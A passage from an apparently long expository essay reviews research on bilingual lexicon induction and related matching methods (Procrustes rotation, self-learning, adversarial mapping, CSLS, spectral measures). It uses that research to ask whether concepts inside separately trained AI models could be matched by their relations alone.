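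Syrota and colleagues found a similar pattern with models of lung cells. For two models trained on different cells, their method matched up to 38% of 10,000 cells to their exact counterparts, but the nearest cell was of the right type about nine times in ten. This is encouraging, because a mineral is more like a type than a single cell. But types can also have close neighbours, and gem dealers need instruments to tell some minerals apart.

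These results suggest that relations could narrow the search for diamond to a handful of candidates, much as the right colour was usually in the top five. Choosing among them would take an anchor or a new kind of observation. Xu and Kanan suggest new kinds of observation for AI models in general, but they haven't tested the idea. If two features respond identically to every input in a test set, more inputs of the same kind can't separate them. Thousands more photographs of rings in shop windows might do very little to separate diamond from moissanite. Close-up views through a facet would be more useful, because moissanite, unlike diamond, splits light into two rays and makes the edges behind it look double.

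## English and Spanish: a dictionary from word statistics alone

The colour experiments matched at most 93 items. Between 2013 and 2018, computer scientists matched vocabularies of up to 200,000 words, which is closer to the number of units in an AI. They wanted to build a translation dictionary from separate texts in two languages, a task called bilingual lexicon induction. Newer language models have replaced their methods for translation, but the English-Spanish match is still one of the best results from matching by relations alone.

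### Vectors for words

A program can learn a vector for each word by predicting which words occur near it. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, describe a model called skip-gram, which gives each word w two vectors, u_w and v_w. Its probability that the word c occurs near w is

p(c | w) = exp(u_w · v_c) / Σ over l of exp(u_w · v_l)

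where l runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors to make this probability high for the words that really do occur near w, which is why words from similar sentences end up close together.

Rotating all the word vectors together changes none of their dot products, so it changes none of the model's predictions. The text therefore determines only how the vectors are arranged relative to each other. A single coordinate means nothing by itself, and two models of the same text can differ by a rotation.

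Mikolov and colleagues plotted the word vectors for some numbers and animals in English and Spanish, rotated the plots by hand, and found similar arrangements. They then translated the 5,000 most frequent English words with Google Translate and fitted a matrix W to map each English vector as close as possible to the vector of its Spanish translation. To translate a new word, the program multiplies its vector by W and picks the Spanish word whose vector is nearest the result.

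On the next 1,000 words by frequency, the first choice was right 33% of the time with small collections of text and 53% with collections of several billion words. These figures count synonyms as errors and exclude names, because the team removed every word with a capital letter. The experiment used the 5,000 pairs as anchors, so it didn't test whether matches can be found without them. But it is good evidence that counterparts exist, since a map fitted to common words also worked for many less common ones.

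### Finding the best rotation

Mikolov's matrix could stretch and skew the vectors as well as turn them. Later researchers got better translations by allowing only orthogonal maps, which leave distances and angles alone. Finding the best one is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. (Procrustes was a bandit in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed, although an orthogonal map does neither.)

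Put the vectors of n English words in the columns of a matrix X, and those of their Spanish translations in the same order in Y. We want the orthogonal W that minimises the total squared distance between WX and Y. Writing tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, we can expand this distance as

‖WX − Y‖² = ‖WX‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(W X Yᵀ)

W doesn't change lengths, so ‖WX‖² equals ‖X‖², and only the last term depends on W. We therefore need to make tr(W X Yᵀ) as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes YXᵀ as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, with entries σ₁, σ₂ and so on that are never negative. Then XYᵀ is VΣUᵀ, and

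tr(W X Yᵀ) = tr(Uᵀ W V Σ) = Σ over i of σᵢ Zᵢᵢ, where Z = Uᵀ W V

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry is 1, which makes Z the identity, so W = UVᵀ.

Here is an example with three words in two dimensions.

| English | Vector | Spanish | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1) | perro | (0.5, 2.3) |
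| horse | (2, −1) | caballo | (1.9, 0.9) |
| cat | (0, 2) | gato | (−1.7, 1.1) |

Multiplying Y by Xᵀ gives a matrix with rows (4.8, −4.8) and (6.4, 3.6). In its decomposition, with numbers chosen to be tidy, U has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the singular values are 8 and 6, and V is the identity. W therefore equals U, a rotation of about 53 degrees. It sends "dog" to (0.4, 2.2), "horse" to (2.0, 1.0) and "cat" to (−1.6, 1.2). Each lands within 0.15 of its translation, and the total squared error is 0.06. If "wolf" is at (3, 1), W sends it to (1, 3), and a Spanish word at (1.1, 2.9) would be a good candidate for its translation.

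The calculation needs the pairs, and it needs both sets of vectors to have the same number of coordinates. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists the second requirement among the obstacles to using the calculation on networks that are built differently.

### Guessing the pairs

Without known pairs, we could try all six ways of pairing the three words and keep the one with the smallest error. The correct pairing has the smallest error, 0.06, but swapping "horse" and "cat" gives an error of only 0.28, because the three words form a nearly symmetrical triangle and a reflection almost fits. The other four pairings give errors between 7.9 and 11.3. With 20,000 words in each language, there are far too many pairings to try.

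W is easy to find from the pairs, and the pairs from W, so a method called self-learning alternates between the two. It guesses some pairs, computes W by Procrustes, pairs each mapped word with its nearest neighbour in the other language, and repeats the last two steps. This can settle on a wrong answer. In our example, if it starts with "horse" paired with *gato* and "cat" with *caballo*, the best W is a reflection that puts each word nearest to its starting partner, so the pairs never change.

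So the loop needs a good start. *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2018) gets one in much the same way as the method for matching faces. It lists each word's similarities to the other words in its own language, sorted by size, and pairs words across the two languages that have similar lists. For example, "two" in English and *due* in Italian should have similar lists.

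We can try this on the three animals, using distances instead of similarities. "Dog" is 2.00 and 2.24 from the other two words, so its closest match is *perro*, with distances of 1.98 and 2.51. "Horse" correctly matches *caballo*, but "cat" also matches *caballo*, by a very small margin. Matching from Spanish to English gets all three right. Given all six guesses, including the wrong one, Procrustes returns a rotation of 43 degrees instead of the correct 53. That is close enough to put every word nearest to its true translation, so the next round uses the right pairs and finds the right rotation.

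Artetxe and colleagues' first guesses on real vocabularies were far worse than that. For English and Italian, only 0.52% of the words in the first dictionary had correct translations, but the loop raised accuracy to about 48%. To keep it from getting stuck, they paired words in both directions, used only the 20,000 most frequent words, and ignored a random share of the similarities in each round, reducing that share as training went on. With a random start instead of the sorted lists, accuracy for English and Spanish fell to 0.02%.

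An earlier method, from Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, starts by comparing the two clouds of vectors as a whole. The team trained a second network, the discriminator, to classify vectors as mapped English or real Spanish. Its loss is

L = −(average of log P(English | Wx)) − (average of log P(Spanish | y))

where x runs over the English vectors and y over the Spanish ones. Meanwhile, they adjusted W to make the discriminator's classifications wrong. If W lays the English cloud exactly over the Spanish one, the discriminator can do no better than guess. After each adjustment, a small correction kept W close to orthogonal.

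This depends on the clouds being lopsided, because a perfectly round cloud looks the same after any rotation. Conneau and colleagues also tried matching only the clouds' simplest statistics, their first two moments, without success. They think the discriminator works better because it responds to the clouds' whole shape, including particular regions. They then used pairs of frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours for Procrustes. Repeating this step usually added less than a percentage point of accuracy.

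### Words that are near everything

In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, a few vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbours of a great many others, while some are the nearest neighbour of none. A program that always picks the nearest Spanish word will therefore offer the same few hubs for many English words.

Conneau and colleagues correct for this with a score called cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS. For a mapped English vector Wx and a Spanish vector y, it is

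CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r_T(Wx) − r_S(y)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. The term r_T(Wx) is the average cosine between Wx and its ten nearest Spanish words, and r_S(y) is the average cosine between y and its ten nearest mapped English words. A hub has a high average, so its score drops more.

Suppose "lynx" has a cosine of 0.62 with *gato*, which is a hub, and 0.58 with the correct *lince*. If *gato* averages 0.60 with its ten nearest English words and *lince* averages 0.45, *gato* scores 1.24 − 0.60 = 0.64 and *lince* scores 1.16 − 0.45 = 0.71, so the correct word wins. (Both scores leave out r_T, which is the same for every translation of "lynx". It matters when the program translates back into English.)

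The correction is essential to self-learning because hubs can dominate the guessed dictionary. Without it, Artetxe and colleagues' method got no translations right in any of the four language pairs they tested this way.

### The English–Spanish scores

Conneau and colleagues used 300-dimensional word vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia. They tested 1,500 words, each with 200,000 candidate translations, and counted how often the top-ranked candidate was correct (P@1).

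| Method | English to Spanish | Spanish to English |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 known words, nearest neighbour | 77.4% | 77.3% |
| 5,000 known words, CSLS | 81.4% | 82.9% |
| Discriminator only, nearest neighbour | 69.8% | 71.3% |
| Discriminator only, CSLS | 75.7% | 79.7% |
| Discriminator then Procrustes, nearest neighbour | 79.1% | 78.1% |
| Discriminator then Procrustes, CSLS | 81.7% | 83.3% |

Without any known word pairs, the full method did as well as the supervised method did with 5,000. Its 0.3-point lead from English to Spanish is about five words out of 1,500, too few to call it better. But matching the supervised method is remarkable, because the program had no examples of English words paired with their Spanish translations.

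The team also needed a way to choose between runs without a dictionary. They translated 10,000 frequent words and measured the average cosine similarity between each word and its proposed translation. In the run they plotted, this average rose and fell with the true accuracy. The face matching had no such measure, because its wrong matches scored about as well as its right ones.

The method was less reliable on other text. Artetxe and colleagues ran it ten times on Spanish news and English web pages, and four runs failed almost completely. Their own method succeeded all ten times, with an average accuracy of 37.3%, far below 81.7%, although the test dictionary and the type of vectors also differed. The best earlier method with 5,000 known pairs scored 36.6% on the same data. If thousands of known pairs don't help, the low score probably comes from differences between the two arrangements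 of words, which better search would not remove.

### How much two Wikipedias have in common

English and Spanish Wikipedia cover many of the same people, places and events, and some articles are translations of others. Linguists call such collections comparable corpora. Artetxe and colleagues object that comparable corpora give a "strong cross-lingual signal" that unrelated texts would lack.

Conneau and colleagues' results for English and Italian support this. Without known pairs, their method scored 45.1% on vectors from general web pages and 66.2% on vectors from Wikipedia. With known pairs, the figures were 44.9% and 63.7%. The team attributes only about two points of the gain from using Wikipedia to a change in how they made the vectors. When they matched English with English, two sets of vectors from the same text matched perfectly, but matching Wikipedia with news articles was harder,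 especially for rare words. The arrangement of word vectors can therefore differ noticeably between two bodies of text in the same language.

The shared subject matter makes the two structures more alike, but it isn't an anchor, because the program has no information about which articles go together. The similarity still limits how far we can apply the result to an AI, whose concepts might come from cameras or laboratory data as well as from text like ours. An AI that learned only from human writing would be a closer parallel.

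### Names and common words in the test

The test dictionaries come from MUSE, a collection that Conneau and colleagues built with an automatic translation tool. For *Lost in Evaluation*, Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019) had people label the words in the German, Danish, Bulgarian, Arabic and Hindi tests, and about a quarter were names. They didn't study the Spanish test, but it comes from the same collection and probably has a similar share of names.

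Names are an odd test of translation because they pick out a person or place and have little other meaning. How well they match depends heavily on what the texts cover. The German and Danish tests share 279 names, and a method trained with known pairs got 89% of them right in German but only 51% in Danish. The team suspects this is because the German Wikipedia, which is much larger than the Danish one, has more in common with the English one.

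They checked this by replacing the German and English Wikipedia vectors with vectors from more varied text.

| Type of word (German to English) | Both from Wikipedia | Mixed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Common nouns | 69.0% | 64.0% |
| Verbs | 57.9% | 55.5% |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 66.4% | 59.4% |
| Names | 83.0% | 37.6% |

If the German test has the average mix of word types for the five languages, names account for about three quarters of the overall drop. The method of making the vectors also changed, so the change of text may not explain the whole drop. The small losses for ordinary words are encouraging for a concept like diamond, which is a common noun. But the method was given known pairs, so although the results show that counterparts survive a change of text, they don't show that a program could find them without such pairs.

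Many other entries in MUSE are spelled the same in both languages. Church (2025), in *Comparable Corpora*, counted 73,471 identical pairs among the 113,286 in the full English–French dictionary, which has 94,681 different English words. A program that copied each English word would therefore score about 78% on the full dictionary. Conneau's method can't do this because it doesn't compare spellings between languages. Still, a list with so many names and borrowings is a poor sample of a language's concepts, though the shorter test list may have fewer of these words.

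The test words are also fairly common, with frequency ranks of roughly 5,000 to 6,500. Rarer words are harder because their vectors are learned from fewer examples. In Mikolov and colleagues' experiments, the correct Spanish word was among the top five guesses for 75% of words ranked just below 5,000, but for only about 60% of those ranked 15,000 to 19,000. With the smaller collections of text, the figure for the rarer words was 25%. Many of the units inside an AI may be more like rare words than common ones.

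Other faults in the test make the scores too low. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues compared two systems on Bulgarian and found 125 words that apparently only the higher-scoring one had translated correctly. For nearly three quarters of these, the other system's answer was also valid but missing from the dictionary, often because it was a different form of the same word. After they checked both systems' errors by hand, the gap shrank from 6.7 points to 0.1.

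Some words have no single correct translation. Church points out that the English "bank" can be *banque* (for money) or *banc* (beside a river) in French, but MUSE lists only *banque*. These methods give each spelling one vector, which blends all its meanings. The vector for "diamond" would combine the gemstone with the playing-card suit and the baseball infield, so even a perfect match for it would be a poor way to specify what a machine should make.

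### What replaced these methods

Researchers soon used mapped vectors as a starting point for translating whole sentences, as in *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018). Most have since moved to models that learn many languages together, whose vectors share one space from the start. Wickramasinghe and de Silva (2025), in *How Good is BLI as an Alignment Measure*, compared old and new methods on the MUSE tests. A combination of mapped word vectors and a multilingual model scored best, with 84.9% from English to Spanish and 89.6% in the other direction. The multilingual model by itself scored only 40.0% from English to Spanish, partly because the nearest word to an English one may belong to a third language. When the researchers removed words in the Latin alphabet from the Russian list, the model's English–Russian score rose from 17.4% to 43.8%.

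A simpler approach is to ask a language model for the translation. *On Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Large Language Models* (Li, Korhonen and Vulić, 2023) tested this on English, French, German, Italian and Russian. With 5,000 known pairs to draw examples from, the best model averaged 60.2%, against 56.7% for the best mapping method. Without any pairs, it averaged 48.7%, only slightly ahead of Artetxe's method at 46.6%. A few months later, the same researchers' *Self-Augmented In-Context Learning for Unsupervised Word Translation* (2024) had a newer model translate words and then translate the answers back. Much like the old self-learning loop, the method kept the pairs that returned to the original word and gave them to the model as examples, which raised the average to 61.8%.

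The newer methods translate better but are weaker evidence of what relations alone can do. The best combination on the Spanish test used a dictionary of 5,000 words and a multilingual model trained on translated sentences. Li and colleagues note that chatbots' training usually includes large amounts of translated text too. Even a model without that extra training has been trained on many languages together, and some of that text probably contained translations. We therefore can't assume that it matched the languages from structure alone, as Conneau's program did.

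In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) took language models that had each learned a single language and used Procrustes to rotate one model's internal vectors onto another's. Across 36 language pairs, a sentence's rotated vector was closest to its translation's vector 88.7% of the time. More flexible maps reached only about 81%, although they had smaller squared errors.

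The rotation also preserved facts that the other model could use. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's vector for one country, rotated it, and inserted it into the German model in place of another country's vector while the German model was completing a sentence about a capital. In 85% of cases, this made the German model more likely to name the first country's capital, compared with about half for random vectors. This also worked in other languages, including Spanish. These results are strong evidence that separately trained models can have counterparts for each other's concepts. But the researchers fitted each rotation to about 4,000 translated sentences, and they didn't test whether a program could find the rotation without translations.

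## English with Estonian, Finnish, Greek and Japanese: where matching failed

Conneau and colleagues' program matched English with Spanish without a dictionary, but the two languages are related and their Wikipedias cover much of the same ground. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, ran the program on languages that have less in common with English. (This is the same Søgaard who later proposed the colour radio.)

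They used the same kind of word vectors as Conneau's team and again scored the program's first choices. They also ran a version that started from a seed dictionary, a small set of known translations. To avoid compiling one by hand, they used every word spelled the same in both languages. Many of these are names or borrowings, though some are false friends (the Finnish word *home* means mould).

| Languages | No known pairs | Seeds from identical spellings | Spectral difference |
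|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.89% | 82.62% | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.83% | 52.63% | 2.56 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.06% | 46.56% | 3.27 |
| English–Turkish | 32.71% | 39.22% | 3.14 |
| English–Greek | 0.07% | 42.96% | 5.01 |
| English–Finnish | 0.09% | 28.01% | 7.33 |
| English–Estonian | 0.00% | 31.45% | 6.61 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.62% | 24.35% | 3.98 |

Without seeds, the program got almost nothing right for Greek, Finnish and Estonian. With seeds it got between 28% and 43%, so these languages do share a good deal of structure with English, and the program had failed to find it. Even without seeds, about one run in ten did as well on these three languages as on Turkish. Replacing the small Finnish Wikipedia with 1.7 billion words from the web still gave a score of zero.

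Søgaard and colleagues suspect that word endings are part of the problem. Finnish has *timantti* for "diamond", *timantin* for "of the diamond" and *timantista* for "out of the diamond", and each form gets its own vector, so one English word has a dozen or more partial counterparts. Their Hungarian results fit this explanation. The program translated only 27% of nouns and 25% of verbs, which take many endings in Hungarian, but over half of the adjectives and adverbs, which usually take fewer. However, Hungarian as a whole scored 45% despite having more than ten grammatical cases, while Greek failed with only three.

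### Measuring how alike two vocabularies are

Søgaard and colleagues tested whether the vocabularies had the same structure by drawing graphs that linked each word to its nearest neighbours. The graphs for the ten most frequent English words and their German translations were not isomorphic, and neither were those for the ten most frequent nouns. Of ten random samples of English nouns and their Spanish translations, only one gave isomorphic graphs.

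A single extra link is enough to fail this test for isomorphism. English and Spanish fail it nine times out of ten, yet the program translates 82% of the test words. Near-isomorphism must therefore be enough to translate most words, so we need a measure of how close two graphs are to being isomorphic.

The team's measure uses a table called the graph's Laplacian, with a row and a column for each word. The diagonal gives each word's number of links, and the other entries are −1 where two words share a link and 0 where they don't. The eigenvalues of this table are a list of numbers that stays the same however we order the words. If λ₁ᵢ and λ₂ᵢ are the i-th largest eigenvalues of the two graphs, the spectral difference is

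Δ = Σ from i = 1 to k of (λ₁ᵢ − λ₂ᵢ)²

To set k, we count how many of the largest eigenvalues it takes to reach 90% of the total in each graph, and take the smaller count. Suppose "cat", "dog" and "horse" form a chain in one language, with "dog" in the middle, and in the other all three are linked to each other. The eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0 for the chain and 3, 3 and 0 for the triangle. Here k is 2, and Δ is (3 − 3)² + (1 − 3)² = 4.

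Across the eight language pairs in the table, a larger Δ went with a lower score for the program without seeds, with a correlation of magnitude 0.89. The same figures give a magnitude of about 0.69 for the seeded scores. Δ therefore seems to reflect how much structure two languages share, and having less shared structure seems to hurt the search without seeds more than the seeded one. This evidence is limited, because there are only eight pairs and three of them have scores near zero.

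A low Δ doesn't guarantee a correct match either. Different graphs can have the same eigenvalues, and two copies of the colour ring would have a Δ of zero even though 18 matches between them fit equally well. The team also needed a dictionary to pick out the translated words, so nobody could compute this version of Δ in advance for an unlabelled AI.

Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, avoided the dictionary by computing Δ on the most frequent words of each language. They also used the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which measures how far the worst-placed word is from its nearest neighbour in the other language once the two clouds overlap as closely as possible. Their third measure, relational similarity, takes known translations, lists the similarities between words within each language, sorts both lists and correlates them. Identical structures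 score 1, but so can different ones, because sorting discards which two words had which similarity.

### Same language, different texts and algorithms

Distant languages differ from English in many ways at once, so it helps to look at cases where the language pair stays the same and the text changes. Søgaard and colleagues trained English and Spanish vectors on 1.1 million sentences from each of three sources: Wikipedia, the proceedings of the European Parliament and medical documents. The program did well when both languages used the same source, but its accuracy was close to zero when the sources differed, for example when English parliamentary debates were paired with Spanish medical documents. Using less text also lowered accuracy, from about 81% to 46.5% with Wikipedia on both sides.

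Changing how the vectors were made caused the same collapse. Skip-gram predicts a word's neighbours from the word, while the related method CBOW predicts a word from its neighbours. Switching the Spanish vectors to CBOW while keeping skip-gram for English reduced accuracy from 81.89% to 0.00%. The Spanish CBOW vectors agreed with people's judgements of word similarity about as well as the skip-gram vectors did, so they were not poor vectors.

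Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, tested matching within a single language. They trained two sets of English vectors on different samples of the English Wikipedia and used Conneau's program to match them. The program matched almost 100% of the words when the same algorithm had produced both sets, and none when different algorithms had.

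This failure is probably the most worrying result in the literature on word matching, because both sides had the same language, encyclopedia and concepts. Hartmann and colleagues showed that a linear map between the two sets existed, so a program given known pairs could have used it. But a linear map can stretch a space as well as rotate it, so the distances in the two sets may still have differed. In that case, relations measured as distances would not have been enough to match the words, even though the sets contained the information needed.

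### Eighty-seven failures among 210 language pairs

VecMap, a program by Artetxe and colleagues, makes its first guesses by comparing words' sorted lists of similarities, and it had succeeded in every test they tried. In *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019) tested it on a harder problem, translating from each of 15 languages, none of them English, into every other, which makes 210 tasks. They scored each task by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all test words of 1 divided by the rank of the correct translation, so a correct translation in first place counts 1, in second place 1/2 and in third place 1/3.

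Without seed pairs, VecMap scored 0.01 or less in all five runs on 87 of the 210 tasks. It failed for all 14 target languages when the source was Korean or Thai, and for ten when the source was Basque. With 500 or 1,000 seed pairs, it never failed and scored higher than without them in all 210 tasks. From Korean to Turkish, for example, the score was 0.000 without seeds, 0.264 with 500 pairs and 0.279 with 1,000. Seeds also improved results for pairs of similar languages, where the method works well without them.

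These results change how we should read the near tie between English–Spanish matching with and without known word pairs. Vulić and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons let methods without known pairs improve the dictionaries they built over repeated rounds (self-learning), while methods with known pairs used them only once. When both kinds of method use self-learning, those that start with known pairs perform better.

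Still, the known pairs explain only part of the results. With 1,000 pairs and no self-learning, the average score over the 210 tasks was 0.101, lower than the 0.140 that VecMap averaged without any pairs, even counting its failures. The best results came from using a few known pairs to start a search that then relied on relations.

Seeds also made matching work between different kinds of text. Without seeds, VecMap found a good solution only for English and Spanish, and only when the texts in both languages came from the same source. With seeds from a dictionary or from identical spellings, it found good solutions for every combination of languages and sources the team tried.

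### Failed search or missing structure

A score of zero can mean that two languages have too little structure in common, or that the search failed to find the structure they share. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2020) distinguished these cases by starting VecMap with ten correct translation pairs and adding ten at a time until accuracy stopped rising. The last column shows the results of the paper's own method, which uses no pairs.

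| Direction | VecMap, no seeds | VecMap, with seeds | Pairs needed | New method, no seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 0.07% | 37.07% | 150 | 37.33% |
| Chinese to English | 0% | 35.20% | 74 | 35.27% |
| English to Japanese | 1.03% | 49.01% | 74 | 48.87% |
| Japanese to English | 32.67% | 33.36% | 97 | 33.08% |
| English to Vietnamese | 0.73% | 47.13% | 137 | 47.60% |
| Vietnamese to English | 0.73% | 57.80% | 110 | 55.53% |
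| English to Thai | 0% | 24.20% | 147 | 21.60% |
| Thai to English | 0.07% | 17.76% | 154 | 13.64% |

VecMap matched Japanese to English quite well without seeds but failed to match English to Japanese, although the two sets of vectors were the same. The shared structure was therefore present in both cases, which strongly suggests that the failure had another cause.

The 74 pairs could not have determined the match by themselves. In a space with 300 dimensions, they fix the rotation only within the 74 or so dimensions that their vectors span, and leave it free in the other 226. But they gave self-learning a good enough starting point to complete the match using the relations among the remaining words.

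Li and colleagues traced VecMap's failures to its first guesses. They measured the average similarity between each guessed translation and the correct one, and found that self-learning works only if this average is above a threshold. The average was above the threshold for Spanish, French, Italian and German, and below it for the four Asian languages.

Matching failed partly because of a defect in the vectors. In the Japanese set, a single direction accounted for 96.7% of the variation among words, compared with 5.6% for the leading direction in the Spanish set. As a result, nearly all the Japanese vectors pointed the same way, and the average cosine between two of them was 0.99. Removing that direction lowered the average to 0.03.

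Their method, Iterative Dimension Reduction, removes the most important direction from the vectors and keeps the next 50. It runs VecMap on these reduced vectors and uses the result to translate the 4,000 most frequent words. Those translations become the starting dictionary for a run with 100 dimensions, and so on up to 300. For English to Japanese, accuracy rose from 10% to 28%, 39% and then 49%. Using fewer dimensions leaves out much of the detail on which two languages differ. Søgaard and colleagues had earlier found some evidence of this when they cut their vectors to 40 dimensions. Accuracy for Spanish dropped to 50%, but for Estonian, Finnish and Greek it rose from about zero to 14%, 15% and 24%.

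Li and colleagues summarise the improvement as a rise from 0% to between 13.64% and 55.53%. That describes most of VecMap's results, but other programs had already succeeded on some of these language pairs. Conneau's program, for example, scored 34.93% from English to Chinese on the same test.

The results for Finnish also depend on the method. Doval, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning*, ran both programs on text from Wikipedia, the general web and Twitter. On Wikipedia, VecMap translated 19.6% of the Finnish test words and Conneau's program none. On general web text, VecMap translated none and Conneau's program 17.7%. Even Spanish reached only about 40% on this test, so the Finnish scores are less poor than they look. Since each program succeeded where the other failed, we can learn little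 about Finnish from the zeros.

Doval and colleagues also found the opposite kind of failure, which a better search would have done little to fix. With vectors from Twitter, neither program could match English with Finnish, and 8,000 known pairs raised the accuracy to only 0.2% for VecMap and 0.6% for Conneau's program. The Finnish tweets contained just 29 million words of noisy text, and their vectors seem to have had too little structure in common with the English ones.

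Even with seeds, Japanese reached 49% and Thai 24%, far below Spanish at 82%. Faults in the test account for some of the difference. Li and colleagues had an expert check 200 of their method's English–Chinese errors, and 25.5% were valid translations missing from the dictionary. If that share held for all the errors, the English–Chinese score would rise from 37% to about 53%. Another 18.5% were close in meaning to the right answer, and only a quarter were plain mistakes such as opposites.

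Without a dictionary, a researcher would also need a way to tell a successful run from a failed one. Li and colleagues ran each method three times and kept the run whose proposed translations were most similar to the original words. In principle, this could work for Finnish too, since if one run in ten succeeds, 22 runs have about a 90% chance of including at least one success. But the researcher would still have to recognise the success, and for the mirrored faces, the wrong matches scored about as well as the right ones.

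### Too little text or too different a language

Some languages score badly even with seeds. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard suspected that many vectors were bad because distant languages often have small Wikipedias, whereas most researchers had blamed differences between the languages. Across many languages, accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with Wikipedia size. All their experiments used seed pairs, so a low score points to missing structure more than to a failed search.

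The first test used Spanish vectors trained on a random sample of about 409,000 words, the amount of text available from the Quechua Wikipedia. Matching with English scored a mean reciprocal rank of 0.037 for this small Spanish sample and 0.054 for Quechua, compared with 0.572 for the whole Spanish Wikipedia. A shortage of text is therefore enough to ruin the match for a language close to English. But a difference between the languages would not show up when both scores are near zero, so the test doesn't establish how well Quechua would match if it had as much text as Spanish.

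Matching can also fail between two sets of English vectors. The team matched vectors from a full training run with vectors from a shorter run or a smaller sample. Frequent words matched perfectly only once the sample had a million sentences, and infrequent words needed five million. Most of the smaller Wikipedias have fewer sentences than that.

Basque is a better test than Quechua because more Basque text is available. It is unrelated to Spanish, although people speak the two languages in the same region.

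| Text used for both languages | English–Spanish | English–Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Random samples of equal size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Samples covering the same topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| Same topics, word endings removed | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard conclude that the variation between language pairs comes mostly from the amount of text and the training. The Basque figures support this only in part. Equalising the amount of text and its topics closed about a sixth of the gap between Basque and Spanish. Most of the narrowing came from removing word endings, which barely changed the Basque score but made the Spanish one much worse. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that Basque would match as well as Spanish under good conditions. The researchers accept that the remaining gap may come from differences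 between the languages.

Their other comparisons support their view better. Once the samples were comparable, Galician, a close relative of Spanish, matched English as well as Spanish did. The gap between Bengali and Tamil, which belong to different families, shrank from 0.101 to 0.031 under the same controls as for Basque. Again, this was mainly because the better-matching language got worse.

Newer results also suggest that language family matters less than people had assumed. Wickramasinghe and de Silva compared ten languages with English, using 5,000 known pairs, and found no clear effect of family. With VecMap, Japanese reached 52.8% and Turkish 51.7%, although neither is related to English. Sinhala, which is distantly related to English but has little text online, reached only 18.1%.

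Some of the English-to-Sinhala errors that look like missing structure come from strict scoring, which rejected words with the right stem but the wrong ending. When Wickramasinghe and de Silva accepted any word with the right stem, another method's English-to-Sinhala score rose from 15.3% to 21.3%, and a multilingual model's rose from 46.6% to 57.8%. In the opposite direction, from Sinhala to English, accuracy was 43.2%.

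These experiments suggest that most failures for small languages such as Quechua come from a lack of text, while most failures for Japanese and Chinese come from poor starting points. Differences between the languages themselves probably matter too, but less than the 2018 scores of zero suggested.

### Words with no counterpart

Spanish has a single everyday word, *dedo*, for fingers and toes. English has "digit", but people seldom use it that way. A matching program has to pick an English word for *dedo*, probably "finger". A test would mark that as correct, but a machine whose concept was *dedo* might report twenty when its goal was to count a person's fingers.

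Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard give *dedo* as an example of a gap that breaks isomorphism, and they think such gaps are relatively rare. The matching scores can't confirm this, because researchers build the test dictionaries from words that have translations, which leaves out words with no counterpart. An accuracy of 82% means the method correctly matched 82% of the test words, all of which already had a known translation.

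In *Cultural Influences on Word Meanings Revealed through Large-Scale Semantic Alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) looked at differences in meaning more directly by comparing the neighbourhoods of 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. Words for numbers, times and family relations agreed best, while words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts agreed much less. Meanings also agreed more between languages whose speakers live near each other, share a history or have similar cultures.

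This is discouraging for diamond, which we might have expected to match across languages because it is a natural kind. A word's neighbours in text depend on what people say about a thing as well as on what the thing is. If one country's newspapers write about diamond mines and another's about engagement rings, their words for diamond will have different neighbours but still refer to the same stones. Numbers are easier to match in this respect, because the nearest neighbours of "seven" are other numbers in any language.

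The method is also somewhat circular, a point Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard made about an earlier report by the same team. Large studies of meaning across languages rely on word vectors, so it is hard to tell differences in meaning from defects in the vectors. Studies that ask speakers directly avoid this problem but cover far fewer words.

A controlled experiment from August 2026 avoids some of these difficulties by looking only at English concepts. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small language models with the same design, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They used 3,000 common English words to rotate one model's vectors onto another's, then checked where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as whether a wedding dress was nearer to red or to white.

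Models that had learned a second language placed the concepts differently from English-only models. This difference was larger than the difference between two English-only models with different random starts, and it remained when both models had seen the same amount of English. A good fit on 3,000 words therefore didn't guarantee agreement on other words.

The effect looks smaller if we measure relations instead of positions. Disagreement about each concept's 25 nearest neighbours rose by only about 0.015 beyond the ordinary variation between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarities between pairs of concepts changed by about 0.04 on average. The researchers also chose concepts where cultures might differ, such as rituals, food and clothing. Diamond might shift less than a wedding dress, although diamonds also have cultural associations, including with weddings.

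### Which of these failures an AI would share

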